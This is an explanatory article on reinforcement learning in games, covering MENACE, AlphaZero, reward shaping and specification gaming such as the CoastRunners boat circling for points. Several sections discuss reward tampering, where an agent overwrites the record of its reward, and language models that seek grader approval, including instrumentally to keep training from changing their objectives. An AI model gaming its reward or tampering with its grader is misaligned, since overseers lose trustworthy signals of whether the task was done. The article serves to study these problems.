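# Reward and punishment training in games, and whether the reward becomes the agent's goal

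## What a reward is, and what it means to pursue one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, such as a game, and receives a number, called the reward, after an action or at the end of play. A training procedure then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that preceded high rewards more likely. Nobody shows the agent the correct move, so it has to find good moves by trying them. Programmers have trained agents to play backgammon, Go and video games this way. AI developers now also use the method on language models, where an automated process called a grader scores the model's output.

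### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, describes a noughts and crosses player that keeps a table with one number for each possible arrangement of the board. The number is the player's current estimate of its chance of winning from there. If the player has the crosses, a board with three crosses in a row gets a 1, since the player has already won. A board with three noughts in a row gets a 0, and so does a full board with no winner, because the example treats a draw as no better than a loss. Every other board starts at 0.5, which is a guess.

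On its turn the player looks up each board that it could produce and usually moves to the one with the highest number. Occasionally it picks some other move at random, because otherwise it would never visit boards that its early guesses had rated too low. After each ordinary move, the procedure shifts the number for the earlier board a little towards the number for the later one:

new V(earlier) = V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

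V is the number in the table, and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, if a board rated 0.5 leads straight to a win, its number rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. In later games the numbers for boards that lead to that one rise too, so over many games the effect of a win spreads back from the last move towards the opening. If the opponent's way of playing stays fixed and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the numbers settle on the true chances of winning for a player that makes the best moves.

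Other games and methods differ in the details but follow the same loop. The agent meets a situation, takes an action, receives a reward and meets the next situation, and the training procedure adjusts the agent based on what happened. The agent's way of choosing an action in each situation is its policy, which can be a lookup table, as here, or a large neural network. In both cases the policy alone determines what the agent does, so a trained player doesn't need rewards to play. If someone turned off the scoring after training, the noughts-and-crosses player would go on making the same moves from the same table.

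### Return, discounting and value

In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. An agent that considered only the next reward would have nothing to go on for most of the game. Training methods therefore work with the return, the total of the rewards from some point onwards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

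Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, γ is 0.5 and an agent receives rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 before the episode ends. The return from the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The return from just after the first reward is 6. So the first step has a reward of −1 but leads to a situation with three times the return of the starting one.

The choice of discount factor γ can determine whether an agent learns anything useful. Suppose a robot gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 at all other times. Without discounting (γ = 1), leaving after ten steps and leaving after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so training does not favour the quicker route. With γ at 0.9, an exit on the tenth step returns about 0.39 and an exit on the twentieth about 0.14.

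The value of a situation is the return the agent is predicted to get from there if it keeps following its policy. In the noughts-and-crosses table, value equals the chance of winning, but only because a win earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. Agents of this kind choose by value, so giving up a queen for a forced mate in chess is the right move even though that move earns no reward itself.

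### Punishment as a negative number

A punishment is a negative reward, and the formulas treat it like any other number. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke earns −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to play. A tee from which the hole takes six strokes has a value of −6. They also mention pleasure and pain as an analogy for what rewards might correspond to in an animal, but this is less helpful for understanding the mathematics.

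Even the sign of a reward is partly a matter of convention. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward raises the value of every situation by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of choices stays the same. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a c of 5, every value rises by 50. A designer could therefore turn every punishment into a positive reward without changing the best behaviour.

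In games that end, though, adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour training favours. If a maze gives a reward of −1 per step, the undiscounted total is −10 for a ten-step route and −20 for a twenty-step one. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to +10 and +20, so training now favours the longer route. The negative rewards had discouraged long routes by making longer episodes add up to less.

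A positive reward also doesn't always strengthen the behaviour that came before it. In many methods the adjustment depends on a prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the agent had assigned to the old one. (The bracket in the noughts-and-crosses rule is a simple case of this.) If an agent predicted a return of 1 from its final move and the reward is 0.4, the error is −0.6 and the move becomes less likely, even though the reward was positive. A reward that the agent predicted exactly produces no error and no change. Sutton and Barto call the error a reinforcement signal, to distinguish it from the reward signal. In one common design, the actor–critic, one component estimates values and another picks the actions, receiving only the error and having no direct access to the reward.

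Whether some system trained like this could feel anything is a separate question, and the equations leave it open.

### Four things that ordinary speech runs together

At least four different things are involved when people say that a chess program plays to win, plays for points, or wants its reward, though they usually mean the same thing by all three.

The designers' intended goal is for the agent to win. The reward function is the rule they write to turn what happened into a number, and they can write it badly. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. Scoring well under the rule as written without achieving the intended goal is called specification gaming. Ordinary training on a faulty rule can produce it without any cunning on the agent's part.

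The reward signal is the number the training procedure actually receives. The reward rule normally determines that number, but a physical process has to compute and deliver it, and that process can fail. Suppose a chess program is rewarded with +1 for a win, and its results are saved to a file that the training procedure reads. If something overwrites the file with +1s, the rule is still sound, but the numbers no longer follow it. Reward tampering occurs when the agent itself overwrites the file, or otherwise changes the process that produces the reward, instead of doing what that process was meant to reward.

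Because the computation of reward defines the task, the textbook framework assumes that the agent cannot change it at will. Sutton and Barto therefore count it as part of the agent's environment, even where it physically takes place inside the same machine. They allow that the agent may know a good deal about how the computation works. The boundary they draw around the agent marks the limit of its control, but an agent running on a real computer may have more control than the people who drew the boundary supposed.

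That leaves what the trained agent is trying to bring about, if anything. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to overlook. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem, and that maximising total reward is the agent's "sole objective". This is true by definition of the problem, but it becomes an empirical claim when applied to a particular program at the end of its training, and it might well be wrong. Testing it requires finding out what the trained policy steers towards.

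### Telling the goals apart

Watching an agent play can't show whether it is pursuing the win, the rule or the number as long as the three always coincide. An agent pursuing checkmate and an agent pursuing +1 can make the same moves in every game where checkmate brings +1, and watching more such games would not help tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper also cites a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. On its training data, its answers looked like those of a program that could recognise the disease.

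To find out whether an agent is pursuing the win or the reward, an experimenter has to offer it a choice between a win with no reward and a reward with no win.

For the test to tell us much, the agent must be able to tell winning apart from getting the reward, and training must stop while the test runs. The noughts-and-crosses player goes on winning after its reward is disconnected, but this is poor evidence that it prefers winning to reward, because its table doesn't distinguish rewarded wins from unrewarded ones. If the updates continue and wins now earn a reward of 0, the numbers in the table fall towards 0 until the player has no basis for preferring one move to another. That would show what the training strengthens, rather than what the player was pursuing when the test began.

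Researchers disagree about whether choosing reward over the task is enough to count as pursuing reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), proposed classifying agents by such choices alone. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably takes reward without the task over the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. He went on to argue that training does not generally produce agents of this kind. Højmark and colleagues also require that the agent represent its grader and that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what it does, which is why their measurements work by changing those beliefs.

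The definitions can classify the same agent differently. Suppose a lamp lights up wherever a game gives points, and an agent has learned to walk to lit lamps. When it must choose between a lit lamp that comes with points but no win and a win that comes with neither lamp nor points, it always goes to the lamp. Turner's definition counts this agent as a reward optimiser, but Højmark and colleagues' definition does not, because the agent responds to lamps and has no notion of points.

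In the stricter sense, which is closer to what most people mean by pursuing something, a reward seeker is an agent that represents its reward or its grader and chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. The chess program that grabs pieces and loses may not be one, because it may not represent a reward function. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and circumstance. For example, a language model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

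An agent can pursue reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking). For example, an agent might aim for high scores because training alters agents that score badly, and the alteration would remove some other objective it has. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers both kinds of agent, which can behave the same way while a grader is watching. Their behavior differs once reward no longer helps the instrumental reward seeker get what it wants. It then has no reason to keep satisfying the grader, while a terminal reward seeker would still pursue the reward. In chess, a terminal reward seeker would try to win only as long as winning was its best route to the +1.

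A capable player trained by reward and punishment might pursue the reward itself, with winning only as a means to it. Or the reward might have shaped the player to pursue something else, such as winning or a habit that went along with winning during training.

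## Noughts and crosses and Go, where only the result is rewarded

In noughts and crosses and Go, a designer can reward a program for the result of the game and nothing else. Many video games also give points for intermediate achievements, which a player can collect without winning. Without such points, the reward and the intended goal agree almost completely. This makes it easiest to see how reward affects a player in games like noughts and crosses and Go, but hard to tell whether the player is pursuing the win or the reward.

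### MENACE, a learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1960 Donald Michie was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh but wanted to work on machine intelligence. His post gave him little access to a computer, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Machine Learning Explained*, so he built a learning machine out of 304 matchboxes. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. He published a first account in 1961 and a fuller one in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963).

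MENACE always moves first. Each box stands for one position that it can face on its turn, with a drawing of the position on the front. Rotations and mirror images of a position share a box, and without that economy the machine would need 2,201 of them. (Michie's paper gives 287 distinct positions. Brooks reaches 304 by counting 1 box for the machine's first move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left.)

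Each bead in a box stands for a move, and its colour shows which square to play. A new machine has four beads of each colour in the first-move box, three in each second-move box, two in each third-move box and one in each fourth-move box. To get a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forwards so that the beads run into a V-shaped partition at the front. The colour of the first bead to arrive decides the move. The machine's whole policy is therefore the set of probabilities given by dividing the number of beads of each colour by the total number in the box.

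The operator leaves each box they use open, with the chosen bead set aside, until the game ends. After a win, the operator returns each chosen bead to its box with three more of the same colour, and after a draw, with one more. After a loss, the operator keeps the chosen beads, so each box used has one fewer.

The opening box begins with only three colours, because the nine opening squares reduce to a corner, an edge and the centre. Suppose its first five games go as follows:

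| Game | Opening drawn | Result | Corner beads | Edge beads | Centre beads | Chance of a corner next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12 = 33% |
| 1 | Centre | Loss | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4/11 = 36% |
| 2 | Corner | Draw | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5/12 = 42% |
| 3 | Edge | Loss | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5/11 = 45% |
| 4 | Corner | Win | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8/14 = 57% |
| 5 | Corner | Loss | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7/13 = 54% |

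The corner opening became more likely after games 1 and 3, even though the machine didn't play it in either game, because the other openings had lost beads. One win outweighs two losses, so the defeat in game 5 undid only part of the effect of game 4.

The same three beads have a much larger effect near the end of a game. In a fourth-move box with three single beads, a win raises the probability of the chosen move from 33% to 67% (4/6), and a loss lowers it to zero. In a fresh opening box, a win raises it from 33% to 47% (7/15), and a loss lowers it to 27%. Michie chose the starting numbers of beads to produce this difference, because he reasoned that a recent choice is probably more responsible for the outcome than an early one.

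### How well it learned

Michie played 220 games against the machine over two days. According to Martin Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962), Michie won easily at first. The machine soon opened only in the corner, and after the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound lines of play to try to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to cope with them, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten. A careful player never has to lose at noughts and crosses, so those losses were partly due to the risks he was taking.

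Brooks doubts that the result is typical. Neither he nor others who have simulated MENACE saw it play that well after 220 games, and he suspects that Michie trained it on carefully chosen games and then played rather loosely against it. In his own simulation he trained separate copies for 4,000 games against three kinds of opponent, then stopped the learning and tested each copy against all three. The figures are percentages of wins, draws and losses for MENACE:

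| Training opponent | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against perfect play with a quarter of moves random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Quarter random | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The copy that trained against perfect play learned to draw every game with that opponent. Against the opponent that makes mistakes, it won only 38% of the time, while the copy that had trained against such mistakes won 56%. A perfect opponent never lets MENACE reach a position from which it can force a win, so the boxes for those positions still hold their original beads, and the machine plays at random there. Training therefore didn't give this copy a general desire to win, though it would be misleading to say that it prefers draws.

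Against weak opponents, the bead rule reinforces mediocre moves too. A move that wins half its games and loses the other half gains one bead per game on average. In Brooks's simulation, the machine started with 1,720 beads and could have more than 35,000 after 4,000 games. Once a box holds a hundred beads of one colour, a single defeat barely changes the odds of drawing that colour.

Michie found a remedy when he moved the machine onto a Pegasus 2 computer. This version stored odds instead of beads, and multiplied the odds of each move by a factor after a win or divided them by it after a loss. With a factor of 2, odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 3 after a win, so the chance of the move rises from 40% to 57%. He then changed the program to judge each result against the average of past results. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the factor is raised to the power of the result minus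 the average. With the same factor of 2, a draw multiplies the odds by about 0.71 if the average is 0.5, which is a punishment, and by about 1.41 if the average is −0.5, which is a reward. The effect of a result therefore depends on how well the player had been doing, much as it does in methods that learn from prediction errors.

### How credit travels backwards

MENACE rewards every move in a won game, including a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, so it needs many games to separate good moves from bad ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. The problem is how to decide how much credit each decision should get when a long series of them ends in success.

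The noughts-and-crosses player in Sutton and Barto's textbook handles this with the update rule introduced earlier, which moves each board's number a fraction α of the way towards the next board's number.

In this example, a line of play passes through boards A, B and C and ends in a win, with α at 0.1 and all three boards starting with a value of 0.5. During the game, the player moves each board's value towards that of the next board. In the first game, A and B stay the same because all three values are equal, but the win, which is worth 1, raises C to 0.55. If the second game follows the same line, B rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505, and C rises to 0.595. A stays at 0.5 because the player updates it before B rises. A third game along the same line raises A to 0.5005.

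So each game carries the effect of a win back by one board, and each update moves a board's value a tenth of the way towards the value of the next board. A program that stored the game and updated the boards afterwards, from last to first, would set their values to 0.55, 0.505 and 0.5005 after a single win. In either order, all three values rise towards 1 if the line keeps winning.

This rule can distinguish a good move from a bad one within the same lost game. Suppose the player reaches a board rated 0.8, then makes a poor move to one rated 0.3, and loses. MENACE would remove a bead for each move. Under the value rule, the rating of the board before the good move shifts towards 0.8, while the rating of the 0.8 board falls towards 0.3. If the poor move was a random experiment, the rule makes no update for it, so the experiment does not lower the rating of the board where the player tried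 it.

Sutton and Barto point out that such a player would learn to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, although it never searches more than one move ahead and has no model of the opponent. The player moves to boards with high numbers in its table, and the boards before the opponent's usual mistake have acquired high numbers, though anyone watching would probably describe the trap as a plan.

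### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A table works for noughts and crosses because the player can visit every board many times. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Go has vastly more. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro replaced the table for backgammon with a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It can estimate the value of a new position from its resemblance to earlier ones. His program eventually played better than the best human players.

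In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, by self-play, with the same program taking both sides. Michie had done something similar on a small scale when he let both players in his Pegasus program learn at once, and after a few hundred games both were close to expert play. With self-play, designers don't have to find suitable opponents, because the opponent improves as fast as the player.

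AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program searches by following hundreds of possible lines of play from the current board. At each step, the search favours moves that have led to good predictions so far, but it also tries moves to which the network gives a high probability and which it has seldom explored. When a line reaches a board that is new to the search, the network predicts the result from there, and the search averages that prediction into its score for every move on the line. A good prediction for one player counts as a bad one for the other. After the search, the program is most likely to play the move it explored most often.

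When a game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner. The training procedure then labels every position in the game with the result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to those labels and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Better predictions improve the search, which then produces stronger games for the next round of training.

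The network learns to predict the average result for the player to move, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. Suppose it predicts 0.2 for a certain board and that player wins. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the prediction slightly to reduce it. If the player had lost, the squared error would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training would have lowered the prediction. If players win from boards like this 60% of the time and lose the rest, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so a prediction of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. Some accounts of the method count a loss as 0, which would change the prediction to 0.6 but leave the program's ranking of moves the same.

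Credit reaches the opening faster here than in the noughts-and-crosses table, because every board in the game gets the final result as its label at once. However, these labels are noisy, because an excellent opening gets a label of −1 whenever the player makes a losing mistake fifty moves later. Only averaging over many games corrects for this.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and reached superhuman strength in all three. It learned which positions were good from the results of games against itself, not from its designers.

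### Rewarding the win or the margin

Even when only the result is rewarded, someone has to decide how much each result is worth. Sutton and Barto's example treats a draw as no better than a loss, while MENACE gets a bead for a draw. A player might have to choose between a risky move that wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, and a safe move that wins 30% and draws 70%. If a win is worth 1 and a draw or loss is worth 0, the risky move scores 0.6 and the safe one 0.3. If a draw is worth 0.5 instead, the safe move scores 0.65 and becomes the better choice. A player trained with the first set of values would seem more willing to take risks than one trained with the second, though they would differ only in the value assigned to a draw.

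Go ends with a score, so whoever trains the player must also choose whether to reward only winning or the margin of victory. Players place stones to surround territory, and the winner may be ahead by half a point or by fifty. Suppose one move wins 95% of the time, with the game decided by one point either way, and another wins 85% of the time, with the game decided by ten. A player rewarded only for winning prefers the first move, while a player rewarded for the margin prefers the second, because its average margin is 7 points rather than 0.9.

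AlphaGo and its descendants often give away points near the end of games they are winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the reward, because all winning final positions are equivalent to a program that predicts only who wins. The paper calls these moves suboptimal, which is true if the goal is the best possible score, but they don't make the program less likely to win.

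A player rewarded only for winning has no basis for choosing between its remaining moves once it is certain to lose. *Traditional Wisdom and Monte Carlo Tree Search Face-to-Face* (2018), a study of the Italian card game Scopone, compared rewards for a program that chooses its moves by search. With two rewards based on the score, the program kept collecting points even when it was going to lose, which the study describes as more human-like.

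Go programmers had long believed that training a program to win by as much as possible doesn't make it win more often. Pasqualini and colleagues found no evidence for this belief in the literature, so they tested it. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, and trained the network to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. To save computing time, they used a 9×9 board instead of the full 19×19. Training ran for 1.4 million games of self-play and stopped when 80,000 further games had brought no improvement.

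The score-trained player ended about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a program from the same research group that had learned 9×9 Go from wins and losses. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the score-trained player should beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. It had held a clear advantage in several of those games.

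Metta's analysis found that the program seemed unable to give up a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to extend its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost the game by overreaching. The paper tentatively suggests that the training scheme caused this.

The score-trained program was also worse at its own task of getting a high average score. Elo ratings measure wins, so a player that traded some wins for larger margins would look weak while doing exactly what it was rewarded for. But this can't explain most of the gap, because a player that loses nearly every game can't get a good average score, and overreaching in a balanced position loses points as well as the game.

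The reason is less certain. The paper repeats a common argument that training is unstable because a single point can change the winner. The scale of the reward may also matter. The program divided the score by 81, the number of intersections on the board, so one point was worth about 0.012 whether it decided the game or only added to a lead. The design is a further complication, because training adjusted each network towards score, but a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. This was also a single training run on a small board, so it is stronger evidence that the method can fail than that it always will.

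In Carcassonne, however, a board game in which players lay tiles and collect points, rewarding the score difference worked better. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared both rewards using players that ran a tree search with 400 simulated games per decision. The player that used the score difference won 45 of 50 games when it moved first and 48 of 50 when it moved second, against an otherwise similar player that used only wins and losses. This is probably because a few hundred simulations give little information about who will win but a good deal about who is gaining points. Rewarding the margin can therefore lead to more wins when a search has little other information, even though the designers care only about winning.

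Some designers mix the two. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, maximises a combination of its chance of winning and a function of the score. The weights are hard to choose. In the earlier example, if a win is worth 1, a bonus of more than about 0.016 per point of margin makes the player switch from the move that wins 95% of the time to the one that wins 85%. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) avoids the problem by altering AlphaZero so that users only have to rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. On a sample game, this version learned optimal play in about the same time as the original.

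### What these players could want

Nothing in MENACE's boxes corresponds to wanting to win. As Brooks observes, the machine has no concept of three in a row. If one box comes to favour the bead that completes a diagonal, this has no effect on any other box where a diagonal is open. Brooks contrasts this with a child who has learned two rules, to complete a row when possible and otherwise to block the opponent's. A simulated player that followed only those rules, and otherwise moved at random, won 86% of its games against random play. MENACE took about 4,000 games to match that rate. The child's rules apply to boards the child has never seen, because they refer to what the player is trying to achieve.

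MENACE does not want beads either. None of its boxes represents beads being added or removed, and the operator does both after the game, when the machine has no more moves to make. An extra bead is a reward only in the operator's description, and its effect is to change how the machine will play.

The case that AlphaZero has a goal is stronger. It can predict results from positions that never came up in training, and its search compares possible futures and favours moves that lead to a high predicted result. If one route to victory is blocked, it looks for another. In that limited sense it pursues winning. One could equally say that it pursues the +1, since its network learned to predict a label that was +1 exactly when the player won, and its play could not show which description is correct.

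But the program cannot consider the label itself. The board it receives contains no information about how the computer records results, and the network is adjusted only after the games are over. The program can only make legal moves, which cannot change the record except by changing who wins. AlphaZero therefore fails the stricter test for a reward seeker, which requires an agent to represent its reward or its grader. The looser test, which is based only on choices between reward and task, cannot be applied because no position offers such a choice.

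That makes AlphaZero a counterexample to one simple version of the worry, that enough skill acquired through reward must make a player pursue the reward itself. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level and does not pursue the reward. Those who expect more capable agents to seek reward can fairly reply that AlphaZero's skill is limited to board games, and that an agent has to know something about its own training before it can pursue the reward as distinct from the win.

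## A boat race and other video games, where points and winning part

Sutton and Barto's warning about rewarding a chess program for captures applies to any subgoal, an intermediate achievement that usually helps towards the real goal. They advise using the reward to specify what the program should achieve, not how. Designers often go against this advice because a reward that comes only at the end of a long game gives an untrained program very little to learn from. Video games seem to avoid this problem, since most already award points for things that good players do.

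### A boat that never finished its race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI article by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the best-known example of what can go wrong. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing-game agents.

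The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again. It timed its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei give no raw scores and don't say how many agents they trained, so the article shows that this can happen but not how often.

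The reward signal matched the rule, and training found a policy that scored well under it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame cases like this on how designers specify the task rather than on a flaw in the learning algorithm. They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

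They describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score. The agent would learn the same thing in either case, but on OpenAI's account the researchers' mistake was assuming that an existing measure would track what they cared about, not adding a misleading hint.

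### Why circling pays

Some invented numbers show how the loop can beat the race. Suppose that a lap of the lagoon takes 20 steps and pays 300 points at the end, and that γ is 0.99 per step. A reward 20 steps away then counts for 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its full amount. The first lap is worth 245 points, the second 201, and so on. An endless series of laps is worth

300 × 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 1,348

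The course takes 100 steps, with 100 points every 10 steps and a bonus of 1,000 for finishing. After discounting, the points along the way are worth about 600. The bonus is 100 steps away, so it is worth about 366. The total is about 966, less than the agent gets in the lagoon.

Over the first 100 steps the course actually pays more, with 2,000 points before discounting against 1,500 for five laps. The loop comes out ahead because it never ends, while finishing the race stops the flow of points. A larger bonus would fix this, but it would have to exceed about 2,043, and the size of bonus needed depends heavily on γ:

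| Discount factor γ | Value of the endless loop | Value of the course with a bonus of 1,000 | Bonus above which the course is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 54 | None needed |
| 0.99 | 1,348 | 966 | 2,043 |
| 0.999 | 14,843 | 1,852 | 15,358 |

An agent with γ at 0.9 follows the course only because the first target there is 10 steps away, while the first reward in the lagoon is 20 steps away. The finishing bonus adds almost nothing to its estimate. Giving more weight to future rewards would normally make the agent race better, but here it makes the lagoon more attractive. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about learning algorithms. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a very good one finds, so a slightly wrong reward can do more harm as algorithms improve.

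The agent doesn't need to do this sum, or to understand that the targets will keep coming back. Suppose its estimate for the start of a lap begins at 0, and after each lap the training procedure sets it to the discounted value of 300 points plus the current estimate for the next lap. The estimate rises to 245, then 446, then 610. After seven laps it passes 966, the value of the course, and it keeps rising towards 1,348. Credit spreads backward in the same way when a noughts-and-crosses player learns its opening moves, but here it travels in a circle because each lap ends where the next begins.

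### Extra points that leave the best policy alone

A similar loop had already appeared in a bicycle simulation. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal.

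*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on this problem (Klassen, 2016), reduces it to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight there takes three ordinary moves and the final one, for a total of 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every ordinary move forwards, the direct ride earns 106, but a move forwards followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1. The rider can therefore put off reaching the goal indefinitely and gain a point from every such pair of moves.

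The designer can fix this by taking the 3 points away again whenever the rider goes back. A backward move then loses 4 points, and a move forwards and back totals −2, the same as before the designer added the 3 points. The direct ride still earns 106.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might stand for progress towards the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

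F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this removes the profit from looping, add up the extra rewards over two moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, discounting the second as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

When the extra rewards are added up, the potentials of the intermediate situations cancel out. After n moves the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the game ends, the designer sets the potential of the final situation to 0, so the total is −Φ(s₀). If the game goes on forever with γ below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The extra rewards therefore add or subtract the same amount for every way of playing from s₀, so the best policy without them is still the best with them.

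In the lagoon, suppose the potential is 100 for each section of the course behind the boat. A lap might take the boat from 300 to 400 to 500 and back to 300. Without discounting, the extra rewards are +100, +100 and −200, which cancel out. With γ at 0.99, a boat that simply sat at a potential of 500 would receive 0.99 × 500 − 500 = −5 on every step, and over an endless wait these small losses add up to the full 500. The boat can't keep credit for progress without finishing. (It doesn't keep the credit after finishing either, since the potential drops to 0 at the end. The reward for finishing has to come from the original rule.)

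Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the game. A bonus of some other form can still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to check.

Potentials can also reward subgoals. In one task from Klassen's lecture, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The description of the situation includes the number of flags collected, and the potential depends partly on that number. Returning to a collected flag's location doesn't increase the count, so it earns no reward. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the targets reappeared and gave points again each time.

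The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation under the best policy. After shaping, every situation would have a value of 0 for the best player, and the agent could find a good move by looking only one step ahead. Designers don't know the true values, or they wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. In a simpler grid, where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, the lecture estimates the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The agent then gains an extra 1.25 for each square it moves toward the goal and loses 1.25 for each square it moves away.

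Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that an agent given extra rewards of this kind makes the same updates throughout training as an agent whose value estimates start at the potentials. This fits Sutton and Barto's remark that a designer's knowledge about how to play belongs in the starting policy or the starting values. The potential works as a first guess that experience can correct, whereas a fixed reward for hitting a target remains however much experience the agent gains.

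Shaping would not have fixed the boat's behavior if the researchers had kept the game score as the basic reward. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, and staying in the lagoon already scored higher than finishing the race.

### A small reward for the means can be enough

A slight error in the reward can make an agent play much worse, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a small example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The example has three situations. In the common one, the agent gets a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate situation, where it gets −1 per step and can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common situation.

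If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 102 steps: 100 waiting, 1 at the intermediate stage and 1 at the goal. It earns 99 points per cycle, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 points per step at the intermediate stage, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, moving on earns 105 points per cycle, or about 1.03 per step. Staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step, so the agent stays. Under the correct rule, it then loses 1 point on every step, the worst average possible. With these numbers, any mistaken reward above about 0.99 per step has the same result.

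The paper's main theorem concerns a particular kind of mistake, in which the reward for a situation absorbs some of its value:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

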